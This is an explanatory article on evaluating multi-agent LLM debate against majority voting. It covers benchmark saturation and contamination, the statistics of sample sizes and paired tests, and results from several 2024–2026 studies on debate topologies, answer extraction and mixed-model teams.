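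Evaluators can avoid most of this with new problems, but those are scarce. ArXivMath takes its questions from the abstracts of recent research papers and adds new ones every month. Anthropic tested Opus 5, whose training data ends in May 2026, on the June release, which had only 49 problems. Opus 5 already solved 90.8 percent of them without tools.

Leading models have nearly exhausted the older benchmarks. In the table, the AIME score comes from Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, the HumanEval score from CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, and the SWE-bench Verified score from Anthropic. The FrontierMath score comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for the model. Fu and colleagues measured the GSM8K score with GPT-4.1, and newer models probably do better.

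| Benchmark | Model | Score (percent) | Problems failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 94.2 | about 6 in 100 |
| AIME 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 0 of 30 |
| HumanEval | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8 | 3 or 4 of 164 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0 | 20 of 500 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 1 of 41 |

LiveCodeBench has no comparable current score, partly because each result depends on which contest dates the evaluator includes. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra contain none of the five older benchmarks (GSM8K, AIME, HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified). Vals AI no longer runs AIME on new models, after the top score reached 98.13 percent in April 2026, according to its *AIME* page. Using a small model doesn't guarantee room for improvement either, unless the model is also old. The 8-billion-parameter ZAYA1-8B has a score of 89.1 percent on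 another results tracker, Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME '26 (Score)*.

The SWE-bench Verified score looks suspicious given the engineers' review. If Opus 5 fails only about 20 tasks, it must pass at least 62 of the 82 they found faulty. Memorization of the published fixes is a likely reason, so the last few points on this benchmark may measure recall more than programming ability.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mostly private research-level problems, was meant to stay difficult for longer. GPT-5 Pro solved only 13 percent of an earlier version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. When the answer key is wrong, a team may lose points for correct answers, and part of the apparent room for improvement doesn't exist.

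Research on agent teams still relies heavily on older benchmarks. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem et al., 2026) reviewed 114 studies, most of them from before mid-2025. Of the 52 that used benchmarks, 29 used HumanEval and only six used SWE-bench. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were the most common models. The pattern continues in newer work such as *Codebook Agent* (Yu, Li et al., 2026), which compares topologies mainly with GPT-4o mini on GSM8K, HumanEval and four similar benchmarks.

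Experiments with GPT-4o mini can show how messages spread errors or how cost grows with the number of connections between agents. The model scores 87.0 percent on GSM8K and 73.1 percent on HumanEval in a single attempt, which leaves room for a team to help, and it is cheap enough for many repetitions. But these experiments are weak evidence about whether a team would help someone who uses a current model, because a current model alone correctly answers most of the questions that GPT-4o mini gets wrong. Testing that requires tasks that the current model still fails. Opus 5 scores 79.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with larger edits, and 68.8 percent on DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks are newly written to avoid contamination.

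### How many questions a comparison needs

Each problem on a 30-problem AIME test is worth 3.3 percentage points, and each task in a 20-task subset is worth five. If an agent solves each of 30 problems with probability 0.8, its score in a single run has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or 7.3 points, so any result between about 65 and 95 percent would be unremarkable. Larger benchmarks have the same problem when the gaps between methods are smaller. In *Codebook Agent*, the new method scores 78.1 percent on 160 HumanEval tasks and the next best scores 77.5 percent, a difference of one task.

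If two systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂ answer separate samples of questions, each system needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. For accuracies of 90 and 92 percent, n is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 questions per system. No benchmark in the table has that many.

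The evaluator can do better by giving both systems the same questions, so that neither gets an easier set. A paired test then looks only at the questions on which the two systems differ. Take 500 questions on which communication produces 30 corrections and 20 corruptions. The net gain is 10 questions, or 2 points. If communication made no difference to accuracy, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a correction or a corruption, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about √50. The test statistic is therefore

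(30 − 20) / √(30 + 20) = 1.41.

The statistic would have to reach 1.96 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so this gain could easily be chance. With 15 corrections and 5 corruptions, the net gain is the same but the statistic is 2.24, which is significant. Readers can't run the test if a paper reports only the two accuracies and not these counts.

The paired test needs about 7.85 × d/g² questions, where d is the share of answers that change and g is the net gain. To detect a gain of 2 percentage points, it needs about 1,960 questions if 10 percent of answers change and 785 if 4 percent do. Pairing therefore helps most when communication changes few answers.

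By the same reasoning, a team can't achieve a significant gain in a single run unless the baseline gets at least six questions wrong. If the team makes five corrections and no corruptions, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063, which just misses the 5 percent level. With six corrections and no corruptions, it is 0.031. Claude Opus 4.6 gets only three or four HumanEval problems wrong, so even a team that corrected every mistake and made none could not show a significant gain. On AIME, the baseline must score 80 percent or less to leave six errors.

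### Repeated runs and the best of many topologies

Even in a paired test, random sampling can look like an effect of communication if each system is run only once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* article describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in the web app and one in Epoch's own software. Each solved six of the 48 problems then in the benchmark, but together they solved eight, so each solved two that the other missed. If the second run had come from a team, an evaluator might have counted two corrections and two corruptions and attributed them to communication, even though the same differences arose here between runs of a single model.

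Averaging several runs reduces this noise. For the agent that solves each of 30 problems with probability 0.8, averaging eight runs reduces the standard deviation from 7.3 points to 2.6. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, averages eight attempts at each mathematics problem, and Anthropic usually averages five. Yu and colleagues ran each configuration once. Eight runs on 30 problems are not equivalent to one run on 240 different problems, so to compare two topologies, the evaluator should average each system's runs on every problem and test the 30 differences between the systems. More runs make the estimate for these 30 problems more precise, but the evaluator needs more problems to find out whether the result holds for others.

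Debate allows a closer comparison, between each agent's final answer and the one it gave in round zero. Some answers would change even without messages, because the agent is answering again. The evaluator can measure how many by running a control group of agents that revise alone for the same number of rounds.

Picking hard questions creates a similar problem. The Apex set in *Beyond Benchmarks*, for example, contains 12 contest problems from 2025 that the best models of the time could not solve. Such a set leaves plenty of room for improvement at first, though Doroshenko reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 81.25 percent by June 2026. But suppose an agent solves every question in a set of 500 with probability 0.5, and the evaluator keeps only the 250 or so that it failed. The same agent will solve about 125 of these on a second try. A team that also solved 125 would seem to have corrected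 that many of the agent's answers, so the single agent has to answer the selected questions again for comparison.

Trying many topologies and reporting the best one inflates the result further. Suppose ten topologies are equally accurate, and any two of them disagree on about 10 percent of 500 questions, as in the earlier example. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.1 / 500), or 1.4 points, so the random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 1 point. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the best topology look about 1.5 points better than it is. Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level also produce at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. Tests against a shared baseline aren't independent, so the exact probability differs, but it is still well above 5 percent.

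The simplest remedy is to choose the topology on one set of questions and report its score on another. If there are too few questions for that, the evaluator can divide the significance level by the number of topologies. With ten topologies, a 5 percent level becomes 0.5 percent for each. The baseline should be tuned as thoroughly as the team. If the evaluator tries ten topologies for the team but only one prompt and one temperature for the voting baseline, part of the team's lead may come from the extra tuning.

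None of these calculations detects a difference in setup. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly as a result, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A team of agents that runs on newer software than its baseline could show a large, highly significant gain that its messages did not cause.

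## Running a debate and comparing it with a vote

Debate designs differ in what each agent sees, how agents are prompted to revise, when the exchange ends and how the final answer is chosen. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version, first released in 2023, which the later experiments in this section follow closely.

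### The procedure step by step

With the four agents and the problem about the baker's rolls, a debate runs like this:

1. Every agent answers the question alone, at a temperature above zero so that the solutions differ.
2. The software writes a new prompt for each agent. Agent 4's prompt contains the three solutions that end in 13, 49 and 13, its own solution that ends in 23, the original question, and a request to answer again in a fixed format.
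3. All four agents answer at the same time. None of them sees what the others write in the current round.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 with the latest solutions, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The software counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

Papers count debate rounds differently. Du and colleagues count the agents' separate initial answers as the first round, so their two-round debates include one revision. The three rounds in *The Cost of Consensus* include two revisions. The round counts below include only revisions.

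The wording of the revision prompt affects how readily agents change their answers. Du and colleagues tested two prompts. The first tells each agent to base its new answer on the others' opinions, and the second presents those opinions as advice. After two revisions on GSM8K, 96.1 percent of GPT-3.5 agents agreed under the first prompt and 92.3 percent under the second. Agents agreed more slowly under the second prompt, but their final accuracy was higher. The prompt in *The Cost of Consensus* goes further and warns each agent that its peers "may be wrong".

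Debate also scored higher when agents saw each other's reasoning as well as their final answers. With GPT-3.5 agents on GSM8K, the score was 85.0 percent with the reasoning and 81.6 percent without it. With 100 questions, that difference could be chance, but Du and colleagues found gaps in the same direction on arithmetic (4.3 points) and MMLU (8.1 points).

The software can also stop as soon as all agents agree. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, observed that agents in full agreement almost never change their answers, so further rounds would mostly waste tokens.

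If the final vote is a tie, the system needs another rule. In *The Cost of Consensus*, every agent states its confidence from 0 to 100, and the tied answer with the highest total wins. This is not much better than a coin toss, because most agents report the same number. In round zero, 78.5 to 95.6 percent of the stated confidences were exactly 100, depending on the model.

### Early results with full and sparse visibility

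Du and colleagues ran most of their debates with three GPT-3.5 agents, each of which revised its answer once. On 100 GSM8K problems, a single agent scored 77 percent, a single agent that checked its own answer scored 75, a vote over six separate answers scored 81, and debate scored 85. The vote and the debate each used six model calls. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so this result alone is weak evidence, but debate also beat the vote by 5 and 8 points on two other sets of GSM8K problems. With ten agents and one revision (20 calls), debate scored 89 percent, while a vote over 50 answers scored 85 percent despite using more calls.

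In those debates, every agent saw every other agent's solution. Li and colleagues tested whether agents need to see so many. They describe a graph by its density,

D = 2E / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and E the number of two-way links. Six fully connected agents have 15 links and a density of 1. If the six form a ring, each sees only its two neighbors, and the density is 2/5. The table shows their results with GPT-3.5 on 100 problems per benchmark. The MATH problems all come from one type of algebra exercise.

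| | Peers each agent sees | MATH (percent) | GSM8K (percent) | Input tokens saved on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 0 | 60.0 | 80.0 | |
| Density 2/5 | 2 | 66.0 | 84.5 | 43.6% |
| Density 3/5 | 3 | 63.0 | 86.5 | 29.1% |
| Density 4/5 | 4 | 67.5 | 83.5 | 12.7% |
| Density 1 | 5 | 64.0 | 84.5 | baseline |

Accuracy doesn't rise or fall steadily with density, and the best density on one benchmark is the worst or nearly the worst on the other. The accuracy differences between graphs therefore look like noise. The savings are more reliable, since they follow from how much text each agent reads.

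Li and colleagues reused the same round-zero answers for every graph, which removes one large source of noise from the comparison. But they lowered the temperature to 0.25 on these two benchmarks, which makes separate answers more alike and may have weakened the vote.

To find out why fewer peers might help, Li and colleagues showed an agent different numbers of right and wrong solutions to three GSM8K questions, 100 times for each combination. Seeing more solutions helped the agent when most of them were right, but made it more likely to go wrong when most were wrong. Sparse debates also took longer to reach agreement, which left more time for corrections. Three questions are very few, but the pattern suggests that full visibility is most harmful on hard questions.

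*The Cost of Consensus* found the same saving with ten Qwen2.5-7B agents on GSM-Hard. Agents that saw two randomly chosen peers per round scored 59.7 percent and used 8,251 tokens per problem. Agents that saw all nine peers scored 58.8 percent and used 18,240 tokens.

### Debate against a vote on seven benchmarks

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of the messages from the effect of having several answers. They scored a vote over the agents' separate answers and another after the debate, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B.

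Two of their seven benchmarks, GSM8K and a set of arithmetic expressions, are mathematical. The other five are multiple-choice and cover professional medicine and formal logic (both from MMLU), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), the likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful (HH-RLHF). The samples contained 100 questions for arithmetic, 126 for logic, 272 for medicine and 300 for each of the others.

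The experiments covered three kinds of debate. In full debate, each agent sees the solutions of all the others, and in sparse debate, it sees only those of its neighbors in a ring. In centralized debate, one agent reads the others' solutions and writes the new answer in each round. Other systems are also called centralized. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| | GSM8K, Qwen | GSM8K, Llama | Arithmetic, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | All seven, Qwen | All seven, Llama |
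|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 87.1 | 73.9 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Full debate, 2 rounds | 88.7 | 79.3 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Full debate, 5 rounds | 83.3 | 78.0 | 67.0 | 85.0 | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 90.3 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 87.0 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Centralized, 2 rounds | 73.0 | 64.0 | 43.0 | 73.0 | 65.5 | 60.9 |
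| Centralized, 5 rounds | 72.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 56.7 |
| Vote without debate | 94.0 | 87.3 | 99.0 | 89.0 | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The vote has the highest average for both models and uses the fewest model calls of the team methods. It uses five, while full debate uses 15 for two rounds and 30 for five rounds.

Some of these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. On GSM8K with Qwen, the vote failed 18 of the 300 problems, and full debate failed 34 after two rounds. One method can have succeeded where the other failed on at most 18 + 34 = 52 problems, so the paired test statistic is at least 16/√52 = 2.2, which is significant. The vote's lead over sparse debate is only 11 problems, which would be significant only if there were 31 or fewer problems that one method solved and the other failed.

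With Qwen, the vote's higher average comes entirely from the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, full debate after two rounds matched the vote or beat it by up to 2.7 points. With Llama, the vote beat full debate on five of the seven benchmarks, including both mathematics ones. The type of answer may explain part of this, since wrong answers coincide more often when there are only a few options.

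Choi and colleagues also tested three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, and the vote and debate never differed by more than 1.6 points. They then gave five Qwen2.5-7B agents different roles, such as mathematician, lawyer and programmer. On GSM8K, the vote scored 93.7 percent and full debate scored 80.3 percent after two rounds, but on the medicine questions debate scored slightly higher, at 84.2 percent against 82.4.

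The result on GSM8K depends heavily on how the scoring program finds the final answer in an agent's text. Choi and colleagues told every agent to end with its answer in curly brackets. They also scored Qwen with the method from Du and colleagues' experiments:

| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B (percent) | Curly brackets | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 87.1 | 66.2 |
| Full debate, 2 rounds | 88.7 | 75.3 |
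| Vote without debate | 94.0 | 67.0 |

With the earlier method, debate beats the vote by eight points instead of losing by five. Revising may give agents more chances to write the answer in a form the program recognizes, which would look like better reasoning. This casts some doubt on the early results in favor of debate but doesn't refute them, because the same method may have worked better on GPT-3.5's text.

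### A model in which debate can't raise average accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which each agent holds a count for every possible answer. The probability that an agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total count, which they call the agent's belief in the answer. Formally, the agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts as its parameters, then draws its answer from those probabilities. In each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it reads, including its own from the previous round.

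Take an agent with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for wrong ones, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5 = 0.6. It reads five answers, one of them its own, from agents that all have the same belief. On average, three of the five are right. The expected belief after reading them is

(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6,

the same as before.

In general, let p be the agent's belief, A its total count and n the number of answers it reads. If the agents that wrote those answers have an average belief of p, the expected new belief is

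(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. The belief can still change in any one debate. In the example, it rises to 0.8 if all five answers are right and falls to 0.3 if none is. These changes average out to zero, so on average debate corrects as many answers as it corrupts.

A vote can still get worse while the average agent stays equally accurate. In round zero, five agents with a belief of 0.6 in the right answer respond independently, and their majority is right with probability 0.683. In full debate, they all read the same five answers, so their beliefs move together. If four of the answers were right, every agent's belief rises to 0.7, and if only one was, it falls to 0.4. Averaged over all outcomes, each agent is still right with probability 0.6, but the next majority is right with probability 0.667. If the agents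 eventually all gave the same answer, the majority's accuracy would drop to 0.6.

Each agent's expected belief in the right answer stays constant when agents are identical and fully connected, but not always when they form a ring. Suppose four agents in a ring each start with one count for the right answer and one for a wrong one, and only agent 1 answers correctly. Agents 1, 2 and 4 read that answer, so their belief becomes 0.4. Agent 3 doesn't, so its belief becomes 0.2. In the next round, agent 3's expected belief rises to 0.25, while those of agents 2 and 4 fall to 0.375. The average over the four agents remains 0.35. Sparse links slow the spread of answers, but in this model they can't make the average agent more accurate either.

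Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that a vote is right, but the bound is loose for small teams. For five agents that each have a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer, the bound is about 0.1, while the exact probability is 0.683.

### How well the model fits

The model leaves out the content of the arguments, so an answer adds one count whether its reasoning is clear or confused. The theorem therefore follows mainly from assuming that agents count answers without judging them. Suppose instead that right answers come with better arguments and add two counts each, while wrong answers still add one. After reading three right answers and two wrong ones, the agent in the example has 9 counts out of 13 for the right answer, and its belief rises from 0.6 to 0.69. Whether debate helps then depends on whether real agents respond more strongly to good arguments than to bad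 ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

The agents' average accuracy stays about the same from round to round on some benchmarks but not on others, although Choi and colleagues describe it as "essentially flat." The table shows the average accuracy of the five Qwen agents in full debate, before any vote.

| Round | GSM8K | Formal logic | Medicine | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.4 | 49.4 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
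| 2 | 72.7 | 44.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 42.5 | 80.3 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 41.6 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 80.2 | 83.4 |

Accuracy is flat on medicine and rises by about a point on CommonsenseQA. It falls by 4.5 points on GSM8K, nearly all of it between rounds 1 and 2, and on formal logic it falls in every round, by almost nine points in total. A separate check on formal logic gave a flatter result. When Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a sparse debate five times from the same starting point, the average accuracy never differed from that of the round before by more than 2.3 points.

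Accuracy on GSM8K may have fallen more than the table shows. If round 1 is the first revision, as the paper's notation suggests, then reading the other solutions for the first time lowered the agents' accuracy from 87.1 to 77.4 percent on GSM8K and from 81.4 to 54.0 percent on arithmetic. If round 1 is instead the agents' separate answers, its GSM8K accuracy should match the single-agent score, but it is almost ten points lower.

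The later rounds on GSM8K do match the model's prediction. Between rounds 2 and 5, the average agent's accuracy stayed at about 73 percent, while the vote's accuracy fell from 88.7 to 83.3 percent, probably because the agents' answers had become more alike.

Missing answers could account for part of these results. As a single agent, Qwen2.5-32B scored only 75.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 87.1 percent for the 7B version, though it did better than the smaller model on HellaSwag. Five copies of the 32B model scored 94.3 percent on GSM8K by voting.

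Replies without a readable answer would produce this pattern. Suppose the 32B model always solves 94.3 percent of the problems, but the scoring program finds no answer in one reply out of five, at random. A single agent then scores 0.8 × 94.3 = 75.4 percent. A vote among five agents still scores about 94.3 percent, because all five replies lack a readable answer in only about one problem in 3,000. Replies in these experiments were limited to 512 tokens, so some may have been cut off before the final answer. Debate replies could also be cut off if agents write more after reading their peers' solutions. Without a count of unreadable replies, it's unclear how much of the decline on GSM8K comes from worse reasoning.

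### Protecting right answers during a debate

If debate turns right answers wrong as often as it turns wrong answers right, preventing some of the harmful changes can improve it. Choi and colleagues tried two ways to do this. In the first, an agent whose answer matches the previous round's majority keeps it. In the second, each agent adopts the majority answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise answers again as usual. They also tested an oracle version, in which any agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. No real system could do this, since it requires knowing the right answer, but it shows how much preventing harmful changes could improve debate.

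| Full debate with Qwen, 5 rounds (percent) | GSM8K | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 83.3 | 70.8 |
| Keep the majority answer | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| Adopt the majority answer 30% of the time | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Oracle version | 96.7 | 82.9 |
| Vote without debate | 94.0 | 76.9 |

Both practical methods recover most of the accuracy lost over five rounds of debate, but they still score below a vote taken before the first message. This makes sense because both hold the debate close to an earlier majority. An agent that keeps the majority answer can't be argued out of it when the majority is wrong, which is when debate could improve on a vote.

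The oracle version shows that the agents often produce the right answer and then abandon it or fail to spread it. Even this version scored only 94 percent on arithmetic, compared with 99 percent for the vote. One possible reason is that protecting right answers doesn't stop the other agents from agreeing on a wrong one. For example, if two of five agents are right and the other three each give a different wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote, but it loses three to two if those three then settle on the same wrong answer.

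### Debate against agents that revise alone

In a debate, unlike a vote, the agents read each other's solutions and answer more than once. *The Cost of Consensus* separates these two differences. Ten agents answered GSM-Hard problems and revised twice. In one condition, they read all nine peers' solutions before each revision. In another, they received the same prompt with only their own previous answer. In a third, they read solutions to unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text has the same effect. A vote over the ten agents decided the result in all three conditions, so the agents revising alone in the second condition still voted as a team of ten.

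| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One first answer (percent) | 25.6 | 24.7 | 19.7 |
| Debate (percent) | 58.8 | 20.7 | 39.3 |
| Unrelated solutions (percent) | 63.2 | 31.3 | 40.3 |
| Revising alone (percent) | 61.0 | 48.3 | 41.0 |
| Tokens per problem, debate | 18,240 | 23,816 | 17,809 |
| Tokens per problem, revising alone | 5,396 | 10,707 | 5,335 |

Debate came last of the three conditions for every model, though Llama's differences are too small to be significant. It cost between two and three and a half times as much as revising alone. Qwen was tested on 1,017 problems and the other models on 100, and each experiment ran three times.

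For Qwen, revising alone succeeded where debate failed in 5.6 percent of 3,051 attempts, and the reverse happened in 3.4 percent. A paired test of this difference gives a statistic of about 4. Each problem was attempted three times, so the attempts aren't independent. But even if all three runs of a problem always had the same outcome, the statistic would be 2.3, and the difference would still be significant.

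Qwen's debaters did better with unrelated solutions than with relevant ones, which shows that much of the improvement over the first answer comes from answering again. This doesn't prove that relevant arguments are useless, because the unrelated solutions were sound arithmetic and may have served as useful examples.

After debate, the average Qwen agent was right 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 54.0 percent when the agents revised alone, so the messages had apparently made individual agents slightly better. But voting added only 2.7 points after debate, compared with 7.0 points without it, so the team that hadn't communicated finished ahead. The same reversal was clearer with Llama. Its agents were individually right 36.9 percent of the time after debate and 32.2 percent after revising alone, but their votes were right 39.3 and 41.0 percent of the time, respectively.

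The reason is that debate made the answers more alike, as in the example with five agents. On average, 83.5 percent of the Qwen agents gave their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0 percent after revising alone. For Llama, the figures were 67.6 and 46.5 percent. Ministral agents, however, agreed less after debate than after revising alone, and their individual accuracy was 14.4 percent after debate, compared with 37.3 percent after revising alone. Seeing the other agents' solutions seems to have made their answers worse.

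These experiments do not show that a plain vote beats debate. The first prompt limited each answer to four lines, which is very short for arithmetic with large numbers. In round zero, at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer on only 39.7 percent of the problems, so a vote on those answers could not have scored higher, while debate reached 58.8 percent. A second attempt clearly helped, and the fair comparison is between debate and other uses of the same number of tokens, such as revising alone or writing one longer answer, which scored 43.5 percent.

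The experiments also limited each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which restricted what the debaters could learn from each other. Fuller arguments might have persuaded agents for better reasons, but they would have used more tokens.

Output limits can also distort such comparisons. On MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, agents could at first write only 350 tokens. By the last round of debate, 82.2 percent of Ministral's replies had no readable answer, and debate scored 26.3 points lower than revising alone. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unreadable replies disappeared and the gap shrank to 3.3 points. Qwen and Llama also scored lower with debate on this benchmark, by 6.0 and 2.7 points. The limit on GSM-Hard remained at 350 tokens, but fewer than 1 percent of replies were unreadable, so missing answers don't explain Ministral's collapse on that benchmark.

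Two smaller tests used stronger models. On 100 GSM-Hard problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6 percent with debate and 63.0 percent when its agents revised their answers alone. After debate, an average of 96.5 percent of the agents agreed, and no team changed its answer in the second revision.

Qwen3-8B, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, scored nearly the same on GSM-Hard in every condition, with 73.0 percent for a vote over the first answers, 72.0 for debate and 73.6 for revising alone. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90 percent, the vote 86 and revising alone 87. The MMLU-Hard scores come from a single run on 100 questions, and a lead of four questions can't be significant in a paired test.

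## Deciding when a debate is worth running

A debate can improve on a vote only on questions that the vote gets wrong, and it can do harm on all the others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide a benchmark by the agents' separate answers. V is the share of questions that the vote gets right. H is the share on which at least one agent has the right answer but the vote misses it, and N is the share on which no agent has it. A debate's gain over the vote is then

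H·R + N·I − V·L,

where R is the fraction of H that the debate recovers, I the fraction of N on which the agents find the right answer while debating, and L the fraction of V that the debate spoils.

Suppose a majority vote gets 70 of 100 questions right. On another 15, at least one agent has the right answer but is outvoted, and on the last 15 no agent has it. If a debate recovers 6 of the outvoted answers, finds 1 that no agent had, and changes 5 percent of the 70 right answers to wrong ones, the net gain over voting is 3.5 questions. If it changes 10 percent, the net gain is zero.

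Debate is most likely to help when the agents make different errors, so that one of them is right when the others are wrong. That agent also has to show the others why it is right, which is easier when checking an answer takes less work than finding it. Debate also has an advantage over voting when the agents hold different information, because a vote can't combine their facts.

An agent that disagrees with the majority is fairly often right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks and revised their answers twice. The final answers split two to one on 39.1 percent of the questions, and the dissenter was right in 25.5 percent of these splits. Majority vote scored 74.3 percent, while choosing the right answer whenever at least one agent had it would have scored 84.3 percent. The dissenters had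 already had two rounds to persuade the others, so a debate can still end in the wrong answer when one agent has the right one.

### Mixed teams and the nine-sample vote

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* tests whether different errors are enough. It compares three agents that answer separately and then revise twice, using nine calls in total, with a vote over nine independent samples. The table shows average accuracy in percent for 23 open models, each in a team with copies of itself, on 100 questions per benchmark.

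| | GSM8K | Arithmetic | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 87.9 | 91.2 | 69.9 | 72.6 |
| Debate | 91.2 | 91.5 | 76.5 | 78.3 |
| Vote over nine samples | 91.0 | 90.6 | 76.8 | 80.6 |

On average, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, but its lead over voting was only 0.2 points, well within the noise. Debate used 3.4 times as many total tokens as voting and took 1.6 times as long. Results for individual models varied much more than the averages. On GSM8K, debate beat voting by 15 points with Mistral 7B but lost to it by 7 points with Llama 3.2 3B.

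Mixing models didn't give debate an advantage either. Eighty teams of three different models scored 88.4 percent with debate, while voting over nine samples from the same three models scored 89.4 percent. The difference was statistically significant and about the same on a second set of problems. But for teams made up only of strong models, debate was ahead by 0.4 points.

Mixed teams overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of identical models. These figures don't show the net benefit of debate because they exclude correct majorities that debate overturned. Across the experiments, 7.6 percent of agents' answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0 percent from right to wrong, so the harm canceled about half of the benefit.

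Extra votes also overturn wrong majorities, even though no agent reads another's answer. Suppose each answer to a yes-or-no question is independently right with probability 0.6. The majority of three answers is then wrong 35 percent of the time. Drawing six more answers and counting all nine reverses 49 percent of those wrong majorities and 13 percent of the right ones, which raises accuracy from 64.8 to 73.3 percent. A debate that overturns 63.7 percent of wrong majorities may therefore do no better than a vote that uses the same number of calls.

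Mixed teams probably overturn more wrong majorities because identical agents often share an error, which leaves no agent to argue for the right answer. The same variety helps the vote, since a mistake typical of one model gets fewer votes. On the two knowledge benchmarks, debating teams of weak or average models beat their own best member by at least 10 points in 19 cases. The average gain over that member in these cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for the vote, so the benefit came from having different models on the team.

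Giving identical models different personas is a poor substitute for using different models. On GSM8K, debate scored 88.5 percent with the most varied personas and 91.2 percent with none. It scored even lower with three nearly identical personas, so the instruction to play a role seems to lower accuracy.

Output and context limits distorted some of these results. Five models wrote such long reasoning that the debate transcripts filled their context windows, and the agents then returned empty answers. This made debate appear 1.84 points worse than the vote, but larger windows reduced the gap to 0.06 points. On GPQA Diamond, an output limit of 4,096 tokens cut off the independent samples more often than the debaters, who could build on their peers' answers. Debate led by 3.2 points under that limit but trailed by 0.6 points under a higher one.

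### Whether agents recognize a better argument

In the constant-belief model of Choi and colleagues, an agent counts the answers it reads and ignores the arguments. Zhao and colleagues add a weight for the evidence behind each answer. If three agents say that 49 rolls are left and one says 13, the argument for 13 has to outweigh the argument for 49 by more than two votes before a reader prefers it. (This assumes that the reader had no preference to begin with.)

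A second theorem, by Hu and colleagues, gives conditions under which debate beats voting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside the constant-belief result. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from reading each other's messages.

To measure how much arguments influence agents, Zhao and colleagues took saved debates in which some first answers were right and others wrong. They kept the question and one agent's first answer fixed and changed only the messages from its peers. On GPQA, one correct solution from the original debate moved the agent about as far as two short messages supporting the right answer. On a corrected version of MMLU, one correct solution moved it further than three such messages.

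They then removed every stated answer from matched pairs of right and wrong arguments of equal length. Both models tested, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, favored the right answer more after reading the right argument than after reading the wrong one. This is direct evidence that the models respond to the content of an argument as well as to the number of peers who agree with it.

The effect did not produce higher scores in mathematics. On MATH500 with Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate among four agents scored 91.7 percent, and a vote over 20 samples scored 92.3. With OLMo-3-7B, the vote led by 3 points. Averaged over all eight test sets, debate beat the vote by 3.2 points with Qwen3-4B, but most of that lead came from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50 percent and the vote 30.

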